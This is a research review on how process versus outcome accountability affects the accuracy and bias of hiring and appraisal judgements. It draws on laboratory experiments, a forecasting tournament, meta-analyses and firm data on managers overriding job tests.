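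If a rule is right 70% of the time, someone who departs from it in one case out of five, without knowing when it fails, will be right in only 30% of those cases. Their overall accuracy will fall to 62%. A manager under pressure to stop making bad hires could lose accuracy in the same way, by dropping a sound procedure after each disappointment.

### Adding up cues or reading a pattern

de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, asked whether process accountability has the same advantage in every kind of task. In their first study, 131 students learned to predict the popularity of mobile phones designed for elderly people. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. After each prediction the students saw how popular the phone really was.

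For some students, each feature added or subtracted a fixed amount of popularity, so a red phone might always be a little more popular than a blue one, whatever its shape. For the others, only the combination of features determined popularity. Students also expected either to be interviewed about how they had made their predictions or to be evaluated only on their accuracy.

Process accountability led to better predictions when the features simply added up, in this study and two others. When the students had to read the features as a pattern, the kind of accountability they faced made no difference.

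The researchers' explanation is that people can predict either by working out a rule for each feature and adding up the effects, or by remembering similar cases. One expert might expect a phone to sell moderately well because its long battery life makes up for its awkward software, and another because it resembles last year's model. Having to explain their method encourages people to use rules, which work when the effects of the features add up, but it doesn't improve their memory for similar cases.

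Hiring is probably closer to the adding task. Comparisons by Kuncel and colleagues showed that formulas that add up scores predict job performance better than people who are free to look for patterns. If patterns mattered a great deal, the people should have had an advantage.

Even where cues interact, adding them up can work well. Suppose performance depends on ability multiplied by motivation, so that neither is much use without the other. If candidates' scores on each are independent and equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5, the sum of the two scores correlates .95 with their product. Adding fails badly only when a cue's effect changes direction, for example if a flashy colour helps to sell a phone with a music player but puts off buyers of a business phone. A better work sample rarely counts against an applicant. Some qualities may help in one job and hurt in another, but an employer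 can use different weights for each job.

Selectors don't always treat hiring as an adding task, though. Sometimes they judge a candidate by remembering a similar person, as in "She reminds me of Tom, and he was excellent." The experiments give no reason to think that asking for an explanation would make such comparisons more accurate, but it might encourage the selector to consider the candidate's scores instead.

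The students also saw the right answer after every prediction, which could teach them how much weight to give each feature. A recruiter without such feedback can still benefit by applying her existing weights more consistently, and some evidence suggests that accountability helps people do this. In earlier experiments with additive tasks that de Langhe reviews, a weighted sum of the cues fitted people's judgements better (a higher Rs in lens model terms) when they expected to justify them.

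### Two later tests

Few independent researchers have repeated these experiments. Sluga repeated the phone task at the same university, with students from the same pool of volunteers and advice from de Langhe. Process accountability again improved predictions, but the effect was about half as large as in the original. The range of uncertainty included both no effect and the original result.

The students accountable for their method also described their thinking as more analytical, and again the difference was about half the original size. Their answers were almost exactly the same as those of their counterparts in 2011, but the students accountable for results described their thinking as more analytical this time, which narrowed the gap. Sluga's process group could also say somewhat more accurately which features mattered, a sign that they may have weighted them better, but they were no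 better calibrated.

In one version of the task, two of the four features had no effect on popularity, to test whether accountable people would give weight to useless cues. The advantage of process accountability was smaller in this version, but the results were too uncertain to show that useless cues were the reason.

Hoffmann and colleagues ran a stricter test, comparing people who had to justify their judgements with people who did not. Participants learned to use the legs, antennae, wings and spots of invented bugs to estimate how poisonous each bug was. They judged 250 bugs in training, and after 20 of these, chosen at random, the justification group had to explain the judgement well enough for somebody else to reproduce it.

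Justifying their judgements made no detectable difference to people's accuracy, either in a pattern task with 144 people or in an adding task with 110. In the adding task, the average error on new bugs was 6.2 points on a scale of 0 to 50 for people who had justified their judgements and 5.8 for those who hadn't. Justification didn't change which strategy people used or how consistently they judged the same bug, so it seems not to have affected how they weighted the information. It made them a little less confident immediately after each explanation.

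The quality of the explanations hardly correlated with how well people had learned the task (−.03 in the pattern task and .16 in the adding task). An employer may therefore learn very little about who judges well from reading selectors' reasons.

Hoffmann and colleagues think that outcome accountability may harm judgement and process accountability may do little to improve it, which would explain why the earlier experiments found a gap between them. Sluga's results fit this, since the groups that differed between the two phone studies were the ones accountable for outcomes. If this is right, an employer gains by no longer judging recruiters on how individual hires turn out, but gains little by requiring explanations from recruiters who were previously not accountable for anything.

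But their experiments may have understated the benefit. Everyone earned money for accurate answers, so even the comparison group had a kind of outcome accountability. The justification group explained fewer than one judgement in ten and never met the person who would read the explanations. Explaining judgements in an interview with a respected colleague might have more effect.

### Ten months of forecasting

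All these experiments were short, but Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 volunteers through a ten-month forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could update their forecasts until each question closed.

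All the volunteers took the same forecasting training. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to be accountable for accuracy, for method, or for both equally. Those accountable for method received monthly scores. Half of the score came from activities that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated how useful the volunteers' written explanations were.

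The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. The table gives the score of each group's averaged forecasts. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score (lower is better) | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
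|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .277 | 63% |
| Accuracy and method | .297 | 61% |
| Method | .330 | 59% |

Outcome accountability, in which forecasters were judged on accuracy, produced the best forecasts, reversing the usual laboratory result. Among individual forecasters, those accountable for accuracy and those accountable for method were about equally accurate on the early questions, but the accuracy group did better on later ones. In every group, forecasters who said they used the training guidelines more often were more accurate. Yet those accountable for method, who had the strongest incentive to use the guidelines, were the least accurate.

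In another comparison, forecasters accountable for accuracy did much better than people who were not held accountable (.282 against .411). That gap is harder to interpret because the second group also received no feedback, and Chang and colleagues say that the two groups weren't well matched.

The researchers didn't split accuracy into lens model terms. The most likely explanation for the widening gap is that people accountable for accuracy kept changing which signs they relied on until they found better ones, which would raise G. People accountable for method had a reason to keep doing whatever earned them good scores.

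The tournament suited this kind of learning far better than hiring does. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy received new scores about three times a month. A manager who hires four people a year would need more than 34 years to make 137 hires. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold where people have fewer chances to learn. For most managers, the short experiments, in which outcome accountability mainly adds noise, are probably the better guide. A large recruitment agency that tracks thousands of placements might be more like the tournament.

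Accountability for method did make explanations more useful to other forecasters, who changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6% of them, compared with 8.2% of those written by people accountable only for accuracy. About 85% of these changes were improvements, whichever group had written the explanation. On a hiring panel, written reasons might likewise help colleagues more than the person who writes them, provided the writer knows something they don't and they read the reasons before settling on their own ratings.

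### Laboratory accountability and the office kind

Tetlock has argued that workplaces rarely meet the conditions that he and Lerner identified. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out that participants in most laboratory experiments don't know what their evaluators consider a good method. Employees usually do know, because their organisation has rules, forms and accepted ways of doing things. They can satisfy the evaluator by following the accepted method, whether or not it works.

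Enforcing a standard makes judgements more consistent and makes people weigh information as the standard requires. Sluga cites a later experiment by Shefali Patil, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers in which people accountable for following an unsuitable standard did worse than people accountable for results. A company should therefore find out whether the competencies on its list predict performance before it makes recruiters justify every choice against them.

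Tone may also affect the results. Patil and colleagues suggest that people can respond differently to "we ask that you explain" than to "you will be required to explain". In many experiments the process group expected an interviewer to ask about their thinking, while the outcome group expected only a score or a bonus. Part of the advantage of process accountability may therefore come from the sense that somebody is interested. Nobody yet knows how large that part is, since a meta-analysis that two of the researchers had begun by 2011 was still in preparation in 2017.

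### When giving reasons makes judgement worse

In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with expert tasters (an average correlation of .55), while those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with them (.11). In a second experiment, students choosing psychology courses also departed further from expert opinion when they analysed their reasons.

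People often don't know why they like a jam. When they have to give reasons, they mention whatever is plausible and easy to describe, such as lumpiness, and adjust their rating to fit. In the lens model, this lowers G, which measures how closely the weights people give to cues match the weights that best predict the outcome.

A 1995 follow-up by Wilson, Sara Hodges and Suzanne LaFleur supports this explanation. Participants formed an impression of a person from 14 descriptions, and the researchers then brought either positive or negative thoughts about the person to mind. Participants who analysed why they liked or disliked the person were swayed by these thoughts much more than those who only tried to remember what the person had done. A recruiter who fills in a justification form just after a colleague remarks that the applicant seemed nervous might be swayed in the same way.

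De Langhe warns that these experiments only partly resemble process accountability, since analysing one's own feelings is different from explaining a method to someone else. Other evidence suggests that the harm isn't general. Hoffmann and colleagues expected justification to make people worse at their pattern task, but it didn't. Instructions to analyse did no clear harm in the experiment by Vincent and colleagues, where a definition of the quality being judged gave everyone suitable words for their reasons, whereas the jam tasters had to find their own. This is an argument for giving selectors clear criteria before asking them for reasons.

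Having to justify a choice can also draw people to options that are easy to defend. Patil and colleagues report experiments by Jerel Slaughter and colleagues on the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Suppose Ann has the better test score and Bea the better interview. If a third applicant is slightly worse than Bea on both, a recruiter can easily justify choosing Bea by writing that she clearly beats someone. In the experiments, people accountable for their method were more likely to be swayed by decoys. The weight they gave each criterion shifted with the options, so a recruiter who did this would weigh the same interview score differently from one shortlist to the next.

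Professionals may also defend the way their own department thinks. *Do the Right Thing* (1999), an experiment with staff of several advertising agencies, simulated a meeting about new advertisements. Participants first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, then saw market research and predicted how much consumers would like each one. The researcher used these predictions to estimate how much weight each person gave to the research and to their own opinion.

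When they expected to justify their predictions, staff from the research and account departments gave the research more weight, while creative staff gave it less. Each group moved towards the style its own colleagues respected, so accountability widened the differences between departments.

The same thing could happen on a hiring panel. A human resources officer who has to defend her ratings might lean harder on test scores, while the team's manager leans harder on his feeling about who would fit in. If the tests are good predictors, her weighting of the evidence will move closer to the best one and his will move further from it, though both could write sincere and detailed reasons.

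Accountability did lead agency staff to make one sensible adjustment. They noticed when the market research was a poor guide to what consumers would like, and relied more on their own judgement. But accountability also made them more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate.

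## Experiments that make selectors justify their choices

Testing whether giving reasons improves hiring requires selectors who must explain their choices, similar selectors who don't have to, and a record of how well the applicants later did their jobs. Most accountability studies have used tasks without job applicants, and most of the rest have used fictional applicants. The main exception is Brtek and Motowidlo's 2002 experiment.

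### Interview ratings checked against job performance

Brtek and Motowidlo's participants were undergraduates playing interviewers. Tsai, Chen and colleagues report in *When Will Interviewers Be Willing to Use High-structured Job Interviews* that each student watched videos of 30 interviews over two sessions and rated the applicants' leadership potential. The students judged only the answer to one interview question. Supervisors had rated the job performance of the people on the tapes, so Brtek and Motowidlo could calculate the validity of the students' ratings.

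*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* (Self, Mitchell and colleagues, 2015) describes the four conditions in Brtek and Motowidlo's experiment. Some students weren't accountable to anyone. Some expected to meet the experimenters and justify the procedure they had used, which is process accountability. Others expected the researchers to compare their ratings with experts' ratings of the same interviews, which Brtek and Motowidlo treated as outcome accountability. The rest expected both.

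Process accountability raised the validity of the ratings and outcome accountability lowered it. Students who expected to justify their procedure also paid more attention to the interviews, which made their ratings more valid.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that asking selectors to explain themselves can make them better judges of applicants. It met two of Lerner and Tetlock's main conditions, because the students knew before they started that they would have to explain their method, and they didn't know what the experimenters would think of it.

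The attention explanation is plausible, and it also suggests a limit to the benefit. Suppose a student's ratings have a validity of .30 and a reliability of .50, meaning that half of the variation in them is random error from lapses of concentration and the like. Removing all of that error would raise validity to .30/√.50, or .42. But McDaniel and colleagues found that two interviewers' ratings of the same interview correlate about .81. At that reliability, perfect attention could raise a validity of .30 only to .33. Students watching their twentieth tape for a psychology experiment probably have more room to improve their attention than a manager who will have to work with the person she hires.

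On the other hand, managers have more to fear from the person checking them than students do. Tsai and colleagues question whether students respond to a researcher's scrutiny the way interviewers respond to their supervisor's, and suggest that a real supervisor's review may make interviewers pay more attention. These two differences would have opposite effects, and nobody has measured either.

The result for outcome accountability is harder to apply to the workplace, where an employer would judge a manager by how her hires turn out. Brtek and Motowidlo's students expected their judgements to be compared with expert opinion, but the researchers measured validity against supervisors' ratings. Students who tried to guess an expert's opinion may have been worse at predicting a supervisor's, which could explain part of the drop in validity.

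Patil and colleagues object that in many accountability experiments the process group may feel more respected than the outcome group, and that objection applies here too. Unlike the outcome groups in some other experiments, Brtek and Motowidlo's did expect a chance to talk, but only to explain why they had succeeded or failed.

The experiment also covers only part of a hiring decision. Students rated one answer at a time, on a tape somebody else had recorded. They didn't choose questions, put an applicant at ease, or weigh the interview against a test score and a work history. Process accountability improved how they collected information, which people already do fairly well. The experiment can't show whether it improves how people combine information, where formulas have their clearest advantage.

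Motowidlo had reported a similar benefit in 1995, when he, Mero and DeGroot found that accountable interviewers gave more valid ratings. Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, which outlines a 2002 review of interview research, mentions the result while discussing why some interviewers seem to predict performance better than others. These differences may be mostly chance, and the review suggests that more structure and accountability could reduce them.

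If an interviewer's ratings have a true validity of .30 and she rates 30 people, the correlation in her record could easily fall anywhere between −.07 and .60 by chance. A company that rewarded interviewers for their individual records would mostly be rewarding luck, so it would do better to ask them how they reach their ratings.

### Rating people who already have the job

The nearest parallel to hiring is performance appraisal. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) gave 247 students an in-basket exercise, which simulates the papers on a manager's desk, and a videotaped simulation of people at work, in two sessions over two weeks. Students who had to justify their performance ratings in writing to the experimenter rated more accurately than those who did not.

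The students had to write down their reasons, so this experiment is closer than the interview experiment to the written forms that many employers use. But they knew about the requirement while they were rating, so the result applies to reasons people expect to give, not to a form they first see after deciding. Wolgast and colleagues cite related research in which accountability improved appraisals because raters paid more attention and took more notes. Brtek and Motowidlo found the same explanation for interviews.

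The benefit depends on who reads the reasons. Self and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Mero, Guidice and Brownlee in which some raters were accountable to the people they were rating and others to a graduate student running the study. Raters who had to face the person they had rated focused on the good parts of the performance and inflated their ratings, while those who answered to the graduate student considered the whole performance and were more accurate.

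A supervisor's opinion can push ratings down in the same way. In *The social context of accountability*, a Virginia Tech thesis, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how well they justified their ratings, and some expected a reward for ratings close to the true performance scores. Half of the women also learned that a supervisor had rated the interviewer poorly. Those who were accountable and knew the supervisor's opinion gave lower and less accurate ratings.

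The thesis also tested people who were accountable but didn't know the supervisor's opinion. They neither thought harder nor rated more accurately, contrary to what psychologists would expect. This counts against the idea that accountability to an audience with unknown views reliably helps, though a single experiment may have been too small to detect an effect.

A rater's severity doesn't matter much if she applies it to everybody, because the ranking stays the same. But a department head usually has an opinion about one applicant, such as an internal candidate he finds difficult. If a panel member lowers only that applicant's scores, the ranking changes.

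### Simple and complex judgements

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022) reviewed experiments that compare outcome and process accountability in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*. They searched five databases up to November 2020 and analysed nine experiments from seven studies. All nine took place in laboratories, and only Brtek and Motowidlo's was about rating interviews.

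On average, people accountable for outcomes did almost the same as people accountable for their process, scoring 0.09 standard deviations higher. Sharon and colleagues then had two nursing researchers rate how complex each task was. In the simple tasks, people accountable for their process did better by 0.96 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from that group would outperform one from the outcome group about 75% of the time. In the complex tasks, people accountable for outcomes did better by 0.48 standard deviations, so the person from the outcome group would do better about 63% of the time.

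If this division were sound, employers could use it by asking interviewers to explain how they rate an answer and holding whoever makes the final decision accountable for the results. However, the complexity scores give it little support.

| Task | Complexity score out of 9 | Classed as |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | 3 | Complex |
| Predicting the popularity of phones | 3 | Complex |
| Decision-making simulation, first experiment | 3 | Complex |
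| Decision-making simulation, second experiment | 2 | Complex |
| Negotiating a sales contract | 2 | Complex |
| Predicting applicants' performance on a task requiring abstract thinking | 2 | Complex |
| Predicting applicants' performance on a task requiring orderly processes | 1 | Simple |
| Judging taped interviews | 1 | Simple |
| Coming up with product ideas | 0 | Simple |

The raters scored each task from 0 to 3 on three aspects of complexity, but no task's total was above 3 out of a possible 9. Forecasting world events for ten months scored only two points higher than rating one interview answer, and one more point would have put the interview task in the complex group.

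The sample sizes also contain at least one mistake. The review lists 80 people under outcome accountability in the interview experiment and nobody under process accountability, which would leave nothing to compare. It also gives the second simulation experiment the same group sizes as the forecasting tournament, 207 and 215. Results within each group of tasks still varied far more than chance would explain. An employer can conclude from the review that neither kind of accountability is better everywhere, but the classification is too fragile to show which kind suits hiring.

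Process and outcome accountability produced different errors in an experiment reported by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*. People learned to make predictions from several cues that were only partly reliable. Process accountability made them follow a rule too closely, and outcome accountability made them depart from it too often.

In the earlier example, a recruiter and a formula disagreed about 20 applicants, and the formula was right about 11 of them. If the recruiter always followed the formula, she would be wrong about nine, including the four whose "broken legs" (rare, decisive facts) the formula couldn't take into account. If she always followed her own judgement, she would be wrong about 11. Process accountability would push her towards the formula and outcome accountability towards her own judgement, so process accountability would be slightly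 better here. With a worse formula, it would do more harm than outcome accountability. Patil and colleagues likewise conclude that the advantage of process accountability depends partly on how well the prescribed rule works.

They also found that the effects of accountability depended on the group's norms. Norms focused on the self weakened the tendency of process accountability to produce too much conformity, while norms focused on other people weakened the tendency of outcome accountability to produce too much deviation. Two companies with different norms could therefore get different results from the same justification form.

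### Accountability for a fair process or for a target

In this section, only Brtek and Motowidlo's experiment and the 1995 study by Motowidlo and his colleagues compare selectors' ratings with real job performance. The evidence that justification makes selectors more accurate therefore comes from closely connected researchers. At least eight other researchers or teams ran the experiments on bias, but they almost always used invented applicants, so nobody can know whether the people chosen would have done better work.

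Selectors who decide carefully may be less biased. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 136 results from simulated employment decisions, with about 22,000 participants, Koch, D'Mello and Sackett found that people preferred men for jobs that men mostly do, but had no strong preference for either sex in other jobs. People with a motive to decide carefully, such as being accountable, tended to show less preference for men in male-dominated jobs. Extra information about the applicants didn't consistently help unless it clearly showed that they were highly competent. However, the studies differed in many ways, so something other than motivation may explain part of the difference.

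Tetlock, Mitchell and Murray argue in *The Challenge of Debiasing Personnel Decisions* that accountability can motivate decision makers to look for facts about the individual that predict job performance. They also warn that selectors can correct too much as well as too little. Self and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mitchell, tested both possibilities.

In one experiment, 297 business students, mostly women, screened 75 applicants for an entry-level management job. For each applicant, the students saw a name, a photograph, years of experience, and scores for technical skill and teamwork. They sorted the applicants into seven categories of fixed size, from "definitely interview" (eight people) to "definitely not interview" (eight people). The instructions let them decide how much weight to give each qualification.

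One group of students worked anonymously. Two other groups expected to answer to an experimenter who suspected that discrimination was still a serious problem. One of these groups expected to explain their process in detail, and the experimenter would check that they had judged everyone consistently and fairly. The other expected to justify their decisions, and the experimenter would compare the share of women and minorities they wanted to interview with a target of 60%, which they could miss if they had an explanation.

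The group accountable for a fair process treated women and black applicants about the same as equally qualified white men. The group with a target favoured women and black applicants. When all groups of applicants had equal qualifications on average, the published probabilities match white women winning 11 of 15 comparisons with equally qualified white men, black women winning 14 and black men winning 13. The evidence is weakest for white women, because 11 or more wins would occur about 6% of the time even if the students had no preference, though the average ratings also favoured them.

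Self and colleagues conclude that accountability for a fair process greatly reduced inequality without creating a bias against white men. The experiment supports the second claim, but it can't show much reduction, because the students who weren't accountable were also fair-minded, leaving little bias for accountability to reduce. The students could also see that they were comparing black and white, male and female applicants, and may have guessed the experiment's purpose.

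The students accountable for a fair process also placed somewhat better-qualified applicants in the "very likely to interview" category than the students with a target did, whether or not white men had better qualifications on average. But qualifications in the "definitely interview" category did not differ significantly, so a company that interviewed only the top eight would have met people with about the same scores under either system. Self and colleagues measured quality by weighting the two skill scores equally, although they had told the students to choose their own weights.

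The target also made students feel slightly less trusted than anonymous students did (4.76 versus 5.06 on a seven-point scale). Students accountable for a fair process felt about as trusted as the anonymous ones.

With a target of this kind, selectors come close to knowing what the audience wants, and Lerner and Tetlock expect people in that situation to agree with the audience instead of thinking harder. The students accountable for a fair process also knew that the experimenter worried about discrimination, but they could satisfy the experimenter only if they could describe a consistent method.

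### When accountability didn't reduce bias

*The effect of accountability on age discrimination in the employment interview*, a University of Houston experiment with 120 participants, used taped interviews in which applicants differed as little as possible except in age, to make age bias easier to test. Role-players aged 25, 40 and 55 answered the same questions in similar ways, and the researchers kept the two most closely matched tapes for each age.

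In 1988 Gordon, Rozelle and Baxter published two studies in which accountable raters showed more age bias than raters who weren't accountable. Self and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which made raters concentrate on remembering details about particular candidates. Gordon and colleagues thought that details matching a stereotype are easier to remember. For example, a rater who expects an older applicant to be set in his ways would more easily remember an answer that fits that expectation.

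Many employers make a similar demand. A manager who must write a paragraph on each applicant at the end of the day relies on memory, so her accounts will tend to include whatever she happens to remember. An interviewer who scores answers and takes notes during the interview relies on memory less. That may be why accountability helped in Brtek and Motowidlo's experiment, where students rated each applicant's answer, but did harm in the age studies. Nobody has compared the two procedures directly.

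Accountability does not always affect ratings. In an experiment by Maria Ashkewe, participants watched a taped interview with an invented Native or non-Native applicant for a human resources job. Native applicants got lower ratings on three of the four measures. Some participants were told that somebody "may" ask them to justify their ratings, but this warning had no significant effect in any condition. It is a weaker demand than an appointment with an experimenter, but it is what most selectors face at work.

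A more encouraging 2004 experiment by Ford and colleagues tested managers for pre-interview bias against African-American applicants for sales jobs. Self and colleagues list it among the studies in which accountability helped. Its participants had more relevant experience than the students in most of these experiments.

The experiments have produced conflicting results on whether accountability reduces bias, and their instructions vary so much that an average would mean little. Accountability seems to help most when selectors expect questions about how consistently they judged people, and least when they have to remember details or meet a numerical target. That pattern comes from comparing different experiments, so it is more a reasonable guess than a finding.

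### Fitting the criteria to the candidate

Even a selector who gives honest reasons may have adjusted them to suit a preference she isn't aware of. Uhlmann and Cohen tested this in 2005. In one of their experiments, people assessed a man or a woman for police chief. The applicant was either streetwise with little formal education or formally educated without street experience.

Participants changed their view of what the job needed, rather than rating the man as more educated or more streetwise than a woman with the same record. They rated education as more important for a police chief when the man had it than when the woman did. When the job was professor of women's studies, they adjusted the criteria in favour of the woman.

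Each of these participants' reasons seems sensible on its own, whether it is "the chief needs to be well educated" or "the chief needs to know the streets". The bias shows only when researchers compare many people's reasons and find that the favoured requirement depends on the applicant's sex. A manager reading one form about one vacancy can't make that comparison.

Norton, Vandello and Darley had found the same habit in 2004. Participants chose between a man and a woman for a job in the construction industry. One applicant had more education and the other had more experience. People tended to choose the man and to cite whichever qualification favoured him. Norton and colleagues called this casuistry, meaning clever reasoning that excuses a doubtful choice, and argued that it lets people look unbiased to themselves and others.

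Self and colleagues found a similar effect for applicants with mixed qualifications. When all groups were equally qualified on average, students rated black applicants with one good and one poor score higher than white applicants with the same scores. The students seem to have given the black applicants the benefit of the doubt. The instructions let them decide which skill mattered more, so they could justify a high or a low rating for anyone with mixed scores.

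Mixed qualifications are common, so selectors can usually find a reason for their favourite. Suppose a selector has four cues about each applicant, all unrelated to one another, and prefers an applicant for reasons unrelated to any of them. The chance that her favourite is behind a given rival on all four is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 16. So 15 times out of 16 she can truthfully name at least one cue on which her favourite is ahead. With six cues, she can do so 63 times out of 64.

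Real cues overlap, which makes it a little harder for a selector to find an honest reason to choose her favourite. If every pair of cues correlated .50, the highest correlation that Sackett and colleagues found between selection methods, the favourite would be behind on all four cues one time in five. The selector could still find an honest reason the other four times. More information about applicants also gives her more reasons to choose from.

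### Criteria set beforehand and reasons written afterwards

In another of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments, participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex showed no discrimination. They had at least as many chances to explain themselves as the other participants, but they could no longer change the job's requirements.

If a selector is allowed to choose her weights after seeing the scores of the five invented candidates from the start of this report, she can justify hiring candidate 5, who has the highest ability score, or candidate 2, who had the best interview. She can't justify any of the others, because candidate 5 equals or beats each of them on every cue. Requiring reasons based on the scores would therefore at least stop her from hiring candidate 3, who tied with candidate 2 for the best overall impression.

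But having to give reasons wouldn't stop her from hiring candidate 2. She could write that the job is mostly about dealing with people and that candidate 2 was clearly the best in the interview, and both statements might be true. Declaring the weights beforehand would stop her, unless she had chosen the lopsided ones that put candidate 2 first.

Even with fixed weights, she can adjust the ratings. Raising candidate 2's interview rating from 4 to the maximum of 5 would lift the total from 13 to 14, enough to pass candidate 4 (13.5) but still well short of candidate 5 (17). When several cues count and each rating has a limit, one generous rating can change a close decision but can't make up for low ratings on the other cues.

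Written standards for each score limit bias more than structured questions alone. Levashina and colleagues describe an experiment by Kutcher and Bragger on bias against overweight applicants. Structured questions reduced the bias, and structuring the evaluation as well removed it. The bias that remained with structured questions alone apparently arose when interviewers judged the answers.

The timing of interviewers' ratings may matter too. Levashina and colleagues compared older and newer studies of structured interviews. In studies from before 1996, women and members of racial minorities scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than men and white applicants. In later studies, which also covered people with disabilities, there was almost no gap (0.02 in the other direction). The older studies more often had interviewers rate applicants at the end of the interview instead of after each question.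 Interviewers who rate each answer as they hear it commit to several judgements before they know the overall score.

The comparison is suggestive at best. Levashina and colleagues looked for the explanation after seeing the results, and attitudes and laws also changed over those years. Three studies of real interviews supplied 120,841 of the 121,571 people in the newer set, while the older studies covered about 5,000 people.

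Selectors who commit to criteria in advance can still choose bad ones. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants could remove discrimination by agreeing beforehand that a police chief needs education, whether or not educated police chiefs do better. An employer can also write bias into the criteria, for instance by requiring an unbroken career. And selectors often know who is going to apply, so a manager may write a job description to fit her deputy, having chosen the candidate before she sees any applications.

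Reasons given after a decision can still help a reviewer check it. If the criteria were recorded beforehand, the reviewer can compare the reasons with them and ask about any requirement that was added later. Without that record, the reviewer can judge only whether the reasons sound sensible, and the reasons in Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment would have passed that test.

None of these experiments compared the two demands and then followed the applicants into a job. The case for setting criteria beforehand comes from an experiment on discrimination, and the case for having selectors expect to explain their method comes mainly from Brtek and Motowidlo's experiment on validity. An employer could ask for both.

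### Getting selectors to keep to the criteria

Interviewers don't always follow a structured format, even when the employer requires one. Brtek and Motowidlo became interested in accountability partly because of this problem, since a company can't watch every interview. Levashina and colleagues suggest recording interviews so that interviewers know somebody could check, and cite Brtek and Motowidlo's result in support. But the students in that experiment watched taped interviews and couldn't depart from the questions. The result shows that people judge answers better when they expect to explain their method, but it doesn't show that recording interviewers makes them ask the right questions.

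Tsai and colleagues offer more relevant, though weaker, evidence from a survey of 327 interviewers. Those who felt more accountable, or were more conscientious or agreeable, said they were more willing to use highly structured interviews. The link between accountability for outcomes and willingness was strongest among very conscientious interviewers. The survey measured intentions, so it can't show how interviewers conducted their interviews. People who like rules may also be quicker to say they feel accountable.

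Accountability would need to be constant to work this way. The Swaddle's *Accountability Alone Isn't Enough to Suppress Workplace Bias* reports on a newer study, by Solomon and colleagues, of people making a series of decisions. Those who had made an unbiased decision so regretted not following their instincts that they tended to reverse it. Solomon says they imagined how things would have gone if they had chosen the person they preferred.

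If a company reviews only some of its hiring decisions, selectors could therefore choose fairly in those and return to their old preferences in the next ones, so the company's audit would make its hiring look fairer than it is. A scoring rule fixed in advance applies to every applicant whether or not anyone is checking, although selectors who can override it may still feel the same regret.

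## Evidence from employers and managers

Unlike the participants in the experiments on formulas, a manager who has met an applicant may know something that a test missed. Employers' records can show whether managers who overrule a test hire better workers.

### Managers who hire against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines 15 firms that began using a job test from the same supplier. All were hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, which the researchers couldn't name but compare to data entry, test grading and call centre work. An early draft covered more than 300,000 hires, according to the trade magazine Carrier Management, while the later revision covers nearly 266,000.

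Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and likely behaviour in various job situations. The supplier's algorithm rated each applicant green (48% of applicants), yellow (32%) or red (20%), based on which answers had correlated with success among earlier workers. The firms encouraged managers to take the colours into account but let them hire anyone.

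Locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired at the same location before and after adoption, while allowing for changes that affected every location. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. The gain was about 14% in a separate estimate that used only workers who had already left. Either gain would matter to these firms, because the median worker stayed 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training.

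This part of the study supports a causal claim fairly well, because locations still waiting for the test show what would have happened without it. However, firms that buy a test probably expect to gain from it, so other firms might gain less. Managers did better with the test than with CVs and interviews alone, but this comparison can't show whether their freedom to ignore the test helped or hurt.

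The researchers measured how often each manager overrode the test. They counted an override for every pair of applicants in the same pool where the manager hired a yellow applicant but not a green one, or a red applicant but not a green or yellow one. They then divided the number of overrides by the largest number possible in that pool. The table shows this calculation for an invented pool of five greens, three yellows and two reds competing for three jobs.

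| Whom the manager hires | Pairs in the wrong order | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 greens | 0 | 0% |
| 2 greens, 1 yellow | 3 | 16% |
| 2 greens, 1 red | 6 | 32% |
| 1 yellow, 2 reds | 19 | 100% |

Real pools averaged 260 applicants, and the average override rate was 22%. The researchers averaged each manager's rate over all the pools she had hired from, 18 on average, to limit the effect of any one unusual month.

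### Better informed or mistaken?

The records don't include managers' reasons for overruling the test, so Hoffman and colleagues drew inferences from the results. A manager may overrule a test because she knows something useful, or because she is biased or mistaken. If managers did it only for good reasons, those who did it most would have the most useful knowledge, and their hires should turn out better.

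Managers who overrode more of the test's results hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools, those with an override rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed about 6% less time, or six days less for someone who would otherwise have stayed 99 days. The test also helped less at locations where managers overrode it more. It lengthened tenure by an estimated 45% or so at a location one standard deviation below the average override rate, and by an estimated 9% or so at a location one standard deviation above it.

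The finding implies that bias and mistakes play a part in overrides, but managers' private knowledge may still be useful. The invented recruiter, who was right about four broken legs but wrong about most of her other disagreements with a formula, would produce the same pattern.

The records show who started work but not who received an offer. A manager who hires a yellow applicant because every green one turned her down therefore appears to have overruled the test. This would happen most often where the job is unattractive, and workers there would also leave sooner. The researchers compared managers within locations and allowed for local unemployment. The result also held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of them. These checks make rejected offers a less likely explanation for the result but do not rule them out.

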